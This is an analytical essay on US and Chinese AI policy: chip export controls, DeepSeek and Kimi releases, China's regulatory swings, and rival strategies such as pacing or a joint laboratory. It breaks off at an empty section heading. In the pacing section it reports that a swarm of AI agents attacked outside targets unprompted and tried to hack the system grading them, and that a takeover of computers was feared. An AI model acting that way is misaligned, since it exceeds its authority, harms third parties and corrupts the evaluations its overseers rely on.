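Officials' statements followed the headlines more closely than their actions did. K3 drew accusations and threats within days, but no one has announced sanctions. After R1, the biggest AI headline of 2025, the government waited eleven weeks and then imposed a restriction that lasted three months. The exception is the November rule, but the headlines in that case were about a corporate scandal. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) described the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to show a crackdown after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

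Trade bargaining and disputes within the administration explain the most, including the H20 reversal, the decision not to blacklist DeepSeek and the delay to the remote-access rule. The evidence for them is also more direct, because it includes officials' own explanations. Lutnick tied the H20 to magnets. Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for moving slowly on Megaspeed, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Asked about the dispute, Trump said there were "two different views", one of which was that "you don't want to insult China".

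This explanation is a little too flexible, because it counts restraint before a summit as protecting the relationship and action before a summit as gaining leverage. A simple version of it would have predicted another delay instead of the November rule. A better account is that bargaining and factional disputes usually kept controls loose until a scandal gave the stricter faction an opportunity to tighten them. This account fits the evidence best, but it is tentative because it rests on fewer than ten decisions, several of them connected.

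### Panic, complacency or neither

Washington did not panic over R1, even if Wall Street did. Keeping a Chinese company's app off official devices was a simple precaution that did not depend on how good the model was.

Washington's response to K3 was not panic either, although Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* used the word for its threats. Sanctioning Moonshot in July on the published evidence would have been much closer to panic, because the government had not shown how the company got its data. Officials may have had secret evidence, but if they did not, their certainty that Moonshot had copied Fable was threat inflation. Trump's claim of "at least a year" erred toward complacency, but there is no sign that he loosened any control because of it.

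The H20 reversal is harder to classify. Little new evidence about Chinese AI appeared between April 2025, when Washington restricted the chip, and July, when it lifted the restriction. If the purpose was to slow China down, either the restriction was too strict or lifting it was too lenient. If the purpose was to gain something to trade for magnets, both steps make sense, but neither was a response to China's position in AI.

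Selling the H200 to China could be sound policy if sales of older American chips slow China's chip industry, but that forecast is disputed. Chan testified that chip controls had slowed Chinese AI in the short run but might speed up the country's chip industry in the longer run. Chinese chips already made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. The sales do not fit well with the November rule, however. Washington approved the sale of more than a thousand times as many chips as a Chinese company may now rent abroad before the supplier needs a licence. Yet renting is easier to reverse, because a data centre can cut off a customer, while nobody can take back a chip that China has bought. Bessent's point that few orders came in is a weak defence of the policy, because Beijing's restrictions were not part of Washington's plan.

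Remote access is the clearest case of complacency, at least by the administration's own standard. The administration wanted to deny China the compute to train its best models, and experts had warned about loopholes within days of R1's release. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce a rule from President Biden's last days in office that required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It had reasons to dislike the rule's breadth, but it took eighteen months to issue a narrower one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule formally rescinded the old one.

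The November rule was late rather than panicked. It addressed a known problem, and Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that some data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 while they apply for permission. Most of the rule's effect will come in 2027. Z.AI's flagship may slip to the first quarter or later, and people familiar with Moonshot expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months. An official who sees a nine-month gap in 2027 could mistake it for a sign that China has run out of ideas, when it would be partly the result of the 2026 rule.

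## China's own policy swings and how each government's reaction feeds the other's

Since 2017, China has aimed to lead the world in AI, but its government has repeatedly changed how much freedom it gives the companies it relies on to do so. Some of those changes followed American advances or restrictions, and American policy has in turn reacted to Chinese ones.

### Four periods of AI policy

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a paper by Singer and Sheehan (2025) for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, divides Chinese AI policy into four periods. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens control and uses technology to drive growth when it feels technologically weak, and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong.

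| Period | Beijing's view of Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with America, perhaps ahead in places | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules, general AI law delayed |
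| From early 2025 | Close to the frontier, after DeepSeek R1 | Sluggish | Uncertain |

The first period began with the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, which aimed for global leadership in AI by 2030. Provinces and cities competed to offer subsidies and build research parks. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the facial recognition market, and many in the Communist Party believed the country had largely caught up. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, replaced the science ministry as the main authority on AI. It made companies register their recommendation algorithms and told them to promote "positive energy". Other regulators stopped the financial company Ant from selling shares to the public and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

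ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended this confidence. The party had judged Chinese AI largely by its strongest applications. Beijing could have learned two years earlier that American companies were ahead in language models, because OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020.

DeepSeek's R1 restored confidence in early 2025, but the economy was weak, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. Singer and Sheehan therefore made no prediction about what Beijing would do next, but they saw early signs of tighter control, including reports that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

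### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The best example of loosening is a regulation that Beijing rewrote in three months. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for chatbots and similar services. The draft would have required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which nobody can do for billions of web pages. If a model produced forbidden content, developers would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat.

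Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggestions for softening the draft. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month earlier, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final version, issued in July, required developers to take effective measures to improve the quality of their data instead of guaranteeing it. It also dropped the three-month deadline and exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public. Developers still had to register their services and uphold "core socialist values", and the Carnegie Endowment paper calls the requirements highly burdensome.

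The July version fits the claim that weakness leads to looser control, but the stricter April draft does not, because regulators published it five months after ChatGPT came out. Policy delay may explain this, with the Cyberspace Administration continuing what it had done for two years until companies, scholars and the economic planning agency (the second signatory of the final rules) persuaded it to change. Regulators in many countries also soften drafts after consultation, so the episode is better evidence that Beijing loosened its rules than of why it did.

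### Confidence or growth

Singer and Sheehan say that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025. If so, it would be hard to tell which one drove policy, but their figures suggest a looser connection. Growth was about 6.5% in the permissive years before 2020, but averaged only 5.3% over 2020 and 2021, when the crackdown began. If a strong economy were enough to make Beijing restrain its companies, the crackdown should have come earlier, so confidence explains the timing better.

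Growth explains the end of the crackdown better. In the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, lockdowns were damaging the economy and senior leaders promised to wrap up the campaign against technology companies. But the Cyberspace Administration kept tightening its rules for AI content and finished a regulation on deepfakes late that year. The weak economy probably led Beijing to ease its pressure on companies in general, and ChatGPT then gave it a reason to ease its AI rules.

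Neither influence fully explains the crackdown. Beijing also destroyed most of the private tutoring industry, which had nothing to do with technological rivalry, and Xi Jinping was campaigning against inequality at the time. Confidence in Chinese AI may have made a crackdown seem safe without being the reason for it. The theory also covers only three changes of direction, and outsiders have to infer what Chinese leaders believed, partly from the same policies the theory is meant to explain.

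### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

A popular account traces the 2017 plan to AlphaGo, a program built by Google's laboratory DeepMind to play Go, a game that comes from China. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment and compared the plan to Kennedy's call for a Moon landing.

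The match against Ke Jie probably came too late to influence the plan, which Beijing issued about six weeks afterwards. The match against Lee Sedol is more likely to have done so. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told The New York Times in 2017 that the Lee match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. They were in a position to know, although people who advise on AI policy may also like the idea that one event showed everyone how important AI was.

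The government had already made AI one of the priorities of its Internet Plus policy in July 2015, eight months before the AlphaGo match. Singer and Sheehan explain the plan through China's wider industrial policy and its success with 5G networks, without relying on AlphaGo. AlphaGo probably made officials more eager for a plan they would have written in some form anyway.

### Policy since mid-2025

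After R1, Beijing's confidence in its technology pushed it toward tighter rules, while the weak economy pushed it toward keeping them loose. So far it has promoted AI at home and tightened control over what leaves the country.

Singer and Sheehan described the AI Plus initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, as closer to a "policy meme" than a plan. In August 2025, a month after their paper, the government set targets of 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Before a major conference in July 2026, officials put AI adoption in major industries above 80%, according to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), though such figures depend heavily on what counts as adoption.

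Xi spoke at that conference the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for more open source and sharing, then said that AI must stay secure and under human control. Some observers concluded from the first point that Beijing had committed itself to open-weight models, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that it had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Beijing could have stopped the release of K3's weights but didn't, so it evidently considered the risk acceptable.

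The commerce ministry was already discussing limits. Over roughly the month before the speech, it had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to talk about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of some, such as powerful tools for writing malicious code, and require licences for others. A model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

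- training that used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by late October, but K3 and three others had passed the second. Models already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether those licences will be a formality or a new means of control. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed an interim registration for open releases within a week. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a 3 December note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the controls as a proposal.

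The draft gives Singer and Sheehan's theory some support. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant, noted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) that the draft covers industries in which China has a growing edge. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese experts said that the country now exports technology as well as importing it and needs rules that reflect this.

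Singer gave a different explanation in July, saying Beijing would have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. That would explain the ban on hacking tools but not why solar power gets the strictest controls of the three sectors, with no exemptions. Solar technology has some military uses, but it is mainly an industry that China dominates, so the controls seem at least partly intended to protect that lead.

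But the controls of 2020–22 restrained companies at home and policed what Chinese users saw, while the new ones mostly stop technology from leaving. Beijing may also have less need to choose between control and progress than it once seemed. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recounts that after Baidu launched its heavily censored chatbot, the China scholar Xu Chenggang predicted that censorship would keep Chinese language models from approaching ChatGPT's level. R1 then came close to the best American models. If censorship hinders developers little, Beijing has less reason to relax it the next time China falls behind.

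### Swings without elections

China's AI policy has changed direction three times in eight years under one party and, since 2017, one leader. Elections therefore can't be the whole cause of unsteady policy, though Tocqueville and Kennan blamed democracy for it in foreign affairs.

Authoritarian rule may make some policy swings larger. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, in *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes* (2017), compared budgets in Brazil, Turkey, Malta and Russia under authoritarian and democratic governments. They found that spending tended to change in more extreme bursts under authoritarian rule, probably because rulers who hear less from the press and opponents notice problems later.

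Ambitious local officials in China amplify signals from the central government, much as candidates and lobbyists do in Washington. Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to buy and promote AI after the 2017 plan, and did the same with DeepSeek's models in 2025, although many already had heavy debts. In November 2026, Chinese internet users mocked the American AI boom by comparing it to the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign. The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US’ AI boom* (2026) pointed out that China has also built too many data centres and leaves much of its computing capacity idle.

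Some of the evidence still supports Tocqueville. China's goal of leading in AI by 2030 has survived every change since 2017, and Webster traces Xi's phrase about open source to the plan that set that goal. Beijing kept the goal while changing how it treated its own companies. The Chinese record is weaker evidence for Kennan's pattern of inattention followed by fury. Beijing did underrate American language models before ChatGPT, but it hardly panicked afterward. It mainly softened some rules and postponed a law, which took little effort and was easy to reverse.

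### From chip controls to DeepSeek

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the 2017 plan, according to Transformer. If AlphaGo did hasten that plan, those fears trace back partly to a Google laboratory's success at Go. By 2021 and 2022, researchers were discussing how to keep anyone from misusing advanced AI, with limits on compute as one option. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how this concern narrowed to China.

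In October 2022 Washington restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Beijing could not know how much harm the controls would do, and they looked like a possible threat to the survival of Chinese AI. Their early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed slightly weaker ones that it could still sell to China.

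The controls also added urgency to China's drive to make its own chips, though self-reliance had been a stated aim of Chinese industrial policy since at least 2015. In May 2024, the government set up a third national chip fund, worth about $47 billion.

R1 owed little to that money. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and trained the model on Nvidia's H800s, weaker chips designed for China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Its engineers may have learned to use chips more efficiently because they had so few good ones, but nobody knows what they would have achieved with better chips.

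Washington and Beijing drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's R1 model. American officials concluded that the export controls leaked and needed tightening. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, quote a report in which a House committee accused Nvidia of skirting the controls and asked whether banned chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI, and argued that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate.

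Both lessons are partly true. The controls seem to limit China's compute, since ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at about a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. R1 showed that a company could do more with limited compute than most people had expected. But each government would have found support for its policy in almost any result. If DeepSeek had failed, Washington could have said that the controls were working, and Beijing could have said that China needed its own chips even more.

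When Washington later allowed sales of the H20 and H200 chips, Beijing restricted purchases of them. In Richardson's arms race model, each side arms less when its rival arms less. But Beijing had learned that Washington could cut off the supply at any time, and renewed sales did not change that. A government can therefore start a rival's push for independence more easily than it can stop it.

### What officials and enthusiasts made of DeepSeek

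The quotations about the H800 come from a larger study in which Liu and Widder compared four sets of texts from the months after R1's release. These were official texts from the American government and Xinhuanet, and public discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

The public discussions mostly avoided the official argument about whether the controls had worked. Reddit users connected the chip with Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but correctly pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. That dependence was hard to reconcile with Xinhuanet's account of a broken blockade.

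Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race helps to create one. Officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, the other side responds, and officials then cite the response as proof of the race. The H800 chip fits this pattern well. American controls led Nvidia to make this weaker chip, a Chinese company did well with it, and American officials used that success to argue for more controls. But a comparison of texts can't show that the talk caused the policy. Officials may have wanted the controls for other reasons and chosen the most persuasive language to argue for them.

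The comparison has other limits. It covers one model over a few months. A state news website is not quite equivalent to government documents. People who discuss chips on Reddit and Zhihu are mostly technology enthusiasts, and Chinese censorship affects what Zhihu users can post.

Other research on Chinese opinion is mixed. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 posts about AI ethics on the social network Weibo. Institutions mostly promoted compliance, while ordinary users often used satire. But *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) cites a study that found that discussion of AI on WeChat was surprisingly similar to that in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

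The mood may also have hardened since. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Readers on Zhihu and elsewhere were overwhelmingly supportive, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu added that he dreaded AI's effect on his own job but kept working on AI because other companies would go ahead without him.

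### A second round in 2026

The next exchange concerned the models themselves. In June 2026 Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable model and Mythos, a related model for cybersecurity specialists. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Washington later lifted the restriction on Fable but not on Mythos. Chinese officials feared that the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, and the founder of a Chinese security company called for China to build its own version. The commerce ministry held its talks about limiting access to Chinese models around the same time, and its draft controls followed in October.

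Rhodium Group, a research company, calls this kind of escalation a snowball effect. Robots are a similar example. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) reported that the United States banned new foreign models of humanoid robots in July, and that China will require licences to export many robots and their parts from 29 December.

The two governments may also be reacting to the same danger, not only to each other. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Beijing might have wanted limits on such models even if Mythos had never existed. It also borrows from Washington while retaliating against it. The 10²⁶ threshold in its draft matches one in an executive order President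 Biden signed in 2023.

Chinese companies have already begun to adjust. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of their latest models before release, and Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship private, though possibly for commercial reasons. Huang and Li reported in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* that officials have also considered making laboratories delay some releases. If officials impose those delays, American analysts will have to estimate the ability of models they have never tested, as their predecessors had to do with unseen missiles.

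## Which objectives hold when the lead changes

Both governments define success in AI partly by comparison with each other. Beijing wants to lead the world by 2030, and the White House called its plan *Winning the Race*. Such a goal shifts whenever the rival moves, so it does little to prevent panic after a surprise or complacency after a success. Officials and outside writers have proposed at least five goals that are more specific, some much steadier than others.

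### What "stay ahead" leaves open

A country can be ahead in one respect and behind in another. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked which capabilities the United States has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Measurements of the gap don't settle this, since they put a single DeepSeek model anywhere from two to eight months behind. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

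When the models look reassuring, Qian writes, people can shift their worry to China's electricity, talent and data. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is not much help without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. People who want reassurance can compare spending instead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that four American companies plan to spend $650 billion this year, while Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, but it suggests that compute would be decisive only in a race to AGI.

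A bigger problem is that a lead is only a means to things Americans would want even if China did not exist, such as safety from attack, prosperity and human control of AI. Safety from attack depends partly on relative position, because American defences have to cope with whatever Chinese attackers can do. Prosperity depends on it much less. If a Chinese model makes an American company more productive, Americans are richer even though the gap has narrowed. Which country built AI systems first hardly matters if those systems escape human control.

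The US government can also influence the lead only indirectly. It invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

One way to compare the five goals is to ask what the government should do under each in the week a rival matches its best model, and after a year with a clear lead.

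### The largest possible lead

The Trump administration wants the largest AI lead it can get. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Both men assume that a lead in AI would be decisive.

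When a rival catches up, a government with this goal should speed up by cutting rules for developers, building data centres faster and tightening limits on what the rival can buy. It should do the same after a year of clear lead, since a bigger lead is always better. Trump thought the country was at least a year ahead that September and still rejected any slowdown. In August, his former AI adviser David Sacks had called a proposal for federal testing before release a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

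A policy that treats no lead as large enough has a steady direction but no limit on how hard officials pursue it, so they never have to decide what the lead is for. Defenders can reply that a lead keeps every option open, including slowing down later, and that companies worried about safety can slow down today. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Sacks told Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Amodei doesn't need permission, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and only a rule that binds them all removes that risk.

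The administration has accepted some precautions. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies joined Trump in signing a voluntary accord, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal oversight teams, work with outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. A government that wants the largest lead can accept measures like these because they take little time, but it would find it much harder to accept one that took months.

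### Spreading AI through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments focus too much on breakthroughs. AI is probably a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry and requires many other changes before it delivers its benefits. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that such technologies shift the balance of power as they spread through economies over decades. He argued that the country that adopts one most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it.

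The usual view is that countries rise by dominating the newest industries. Ding compared the two ideas across three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and maintain iron machinery, and it mechanised a wider range of industries.
- In the decades before 1914, Germany dominated synthetic dyes, one of the most advanced new industries. But the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories.
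- In the late 1980s Japan sold about half the world's computer chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not. Ding's explanation is that America trained more software engineers, so ordinary businesses there adopted computers faster.

Adoption can be slow. Around 1900, almost twenty years after the first American power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share took another two decades to reach half, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

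If Ding is right, this is the steadiest goal on the list, because a rival's new model changes little. The government should keep training engineers, setting technical standards and helping small businesses adopt AI, whether a rival has just released a new model or the country has held a clear lead for a year. It could also let those businesses use the rival's model after security checks.

The theory is less useful for sudden dangers because it explains productivity over decades, while a hostile state with a powerful hacking model could do serious harm within weeks. With only three cases, other explanations also remain possible, such as America's size and natural resources. Unlike electric motors, AI could help design better versions of itself. If it takes over most AI research, one country might gain a decisive advantage long before most of its businesses have reorganised around the technology.

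A supporter of Ding could answer that a laboratory's lead becomes national power only through factories, power grids and armies, which change slowly. Kimi K3 supports this argument, because a rival can copy much of a model within months but cannot train a workforce that fast. Still, wide adoption alone does nothing to keep AI under human control, and a country that relies on AI everywhere has more to lose if the AI fails.

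Politicians often use "diffusion" for the spread of a country's AI abroad, which is a different goal from adoption at home. Chhabra (2025), who handles national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that America and China were competing both to build the best models and to shape the global AI ecosystem. A country could win the second contest while its own businesses hardly used AI.

### Slowing down while ahead

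Dario Amodei considers a lead useful because it provides time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for needing more time. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

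He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition here, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

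Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

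After a year of clear lead, the government should slow the companies down and make sure they use the time for safety research. Once a rival catches up, the government has much less room to do this. Amodei wrote, in a passage Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. At parity, the government could keep the evaluators and the tests but would have to give up most of the delay. This plan therefore depends more than the others on a good estimate of the gap, and a false alarm could end the caution while it was working.

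Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but even the usual lead is perhaps nine months at most, counting unreleased models. The rest of that time would have to come from slowing China as well.

ChinaTalk argues that slowing American companies would automatically slow Chinese developers somewhat, because they save effort by following close behind. They distil American models, reuse proven methods, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, their Chinese rivals would have roughly six months less progress to learn from.

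Limits on compute may also shrink the lead less than people expect. The Institute for Progress equated America's 16-fold advantage in compute with a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies halved the compute they use to build stronger models, they would lose about three months of their lead. That loss would leave about six months of a nine-month lead, but it would erase a three-month lead.

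Critics object to different parts of the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace Amodei wanted to set. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto. The New Indian Express doubts that anyone could verify a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei models the limit on SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

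Amodei has a good reply to Karpf. He wants laws precisely because nobody should rely on technology companies to regulate themselves. Embedded evaluators could check American companies, but China has not agreed to admit any. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that even in America, companies have not given evaluators fully employee-like access because they want to protect their trade secrets. Thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that the tests will have enough force.

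The November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). They may be received better after January, when the Democrats take control of Congress, though Trump still prefers what he calls "self-policing".

### A truce between equals

Amodei's plan is least useful at parity, but the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think parity is the best time to stop racing. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at mile zero should run, but if both start at mile zero, they should agree to cancel the race.

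Suppose winning the AI race is worth 60 to a country, losing is worth −100, and an agreement to share the benefits is worth 20 to each side. If a country has a probability *p* of winning, racing is worth 60*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 20 only if *p* is above 75%. Both countries therefore prefer the agreement as long as each has between a 25% and a 75% chance of winning. If racing also has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster worth −100 to each country, this range widens to about 6% to 94%.

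In the patent-race models, evenly matched rivals sprinted because they had no way to agree to stop. To make such an agreement possible, Goldstein and Salib say the government should propose a joint laboratory the week a rival catches up. The laboratory would have an American and a Chinese chief executive, and the two countries would share control and tax revenue equally. Both would then get the most powerful systems at the same time. Inspections could follow the example of New START, the treaty under which America and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces until that cooperation broke down during the war in Ukraine.

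After a year with a clear lead, the government should still want a deal, but its reasons are weaker. A country that is confident of winning gives up more by sharing, so the main reason for a deal is then the danger of a disaster.

Goldstein and Salib also consider whether rewards might grow faster than the lead. In their example, AI that is 5% better might capture an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might capture 20%. They reply that this gives a country a reason to race when it is ahead, but not when it is level with its rival, because the first steps are worth the least and the rival can match them. This is only partly convincing, because the first steps lead to the more valuable later ones. A country that expected its rival to respond slowly would still want to race from the start.

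China would also have to agree. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) accepts that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and recommends using the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. Threats may get Beijing to negotiate, but the 2022 chip controls also led it to depend less on American technology. So far the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than a shared laboratory.

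### Plans for eight futures

Each of the four goals so far works best if a particular forecast is right. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the government, tried to avoid choosing one. Their Foreign Affairs essay of January 2026, which Kritik Bakis republished as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), starts from three questions:

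- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself), or will it level off for a long time, with uneven abilities?
- Will other countries find it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using and copying what others build?

Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

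| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What Washington should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Perhaps mobilise as for the atomic bomb; tighten chip controls as far as possible; try for mutual restraint |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and slow down enough for safety to keep up |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and strengthen defences against attacks |
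| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences and spread safe systems |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily and push adoption at home and abroad |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Compete to spread American systems around the world |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the global default, often with open models |

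The government would choose the world it thinks most likely as a base case, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. Intelligence agencies would watch for evidence on the three questions and update the odds.

When a rival matches the best American model, officials would ask how much the news changes those odds. The release of Kimi K3, for instance, was evidence that catching up is fairly easy, which makes Worlds Three and Seven more likely, but it was weak evidence on whether superintelligence is possible. After a year of clear lead, officials would give more weight to the worlds where catching up is hard, and use the quiet period to prepare for the worlds where it is easy.

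Planning for every scenario can become an excuse to fund everything. It also can't settle a choice between incompatible policies, since a country can't both sprint and slow down. An official who wants a particular policy can also pick the scenario that favours it. Sullivan and Feldman reply that people already make hidden assumptions about the future, and stating them lets others see whether a dispute is about the policy or the forecast. They also want officials to ask which policies would do damage if the base case proved wrong and which they could reverse.

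### Three policies in four worlds

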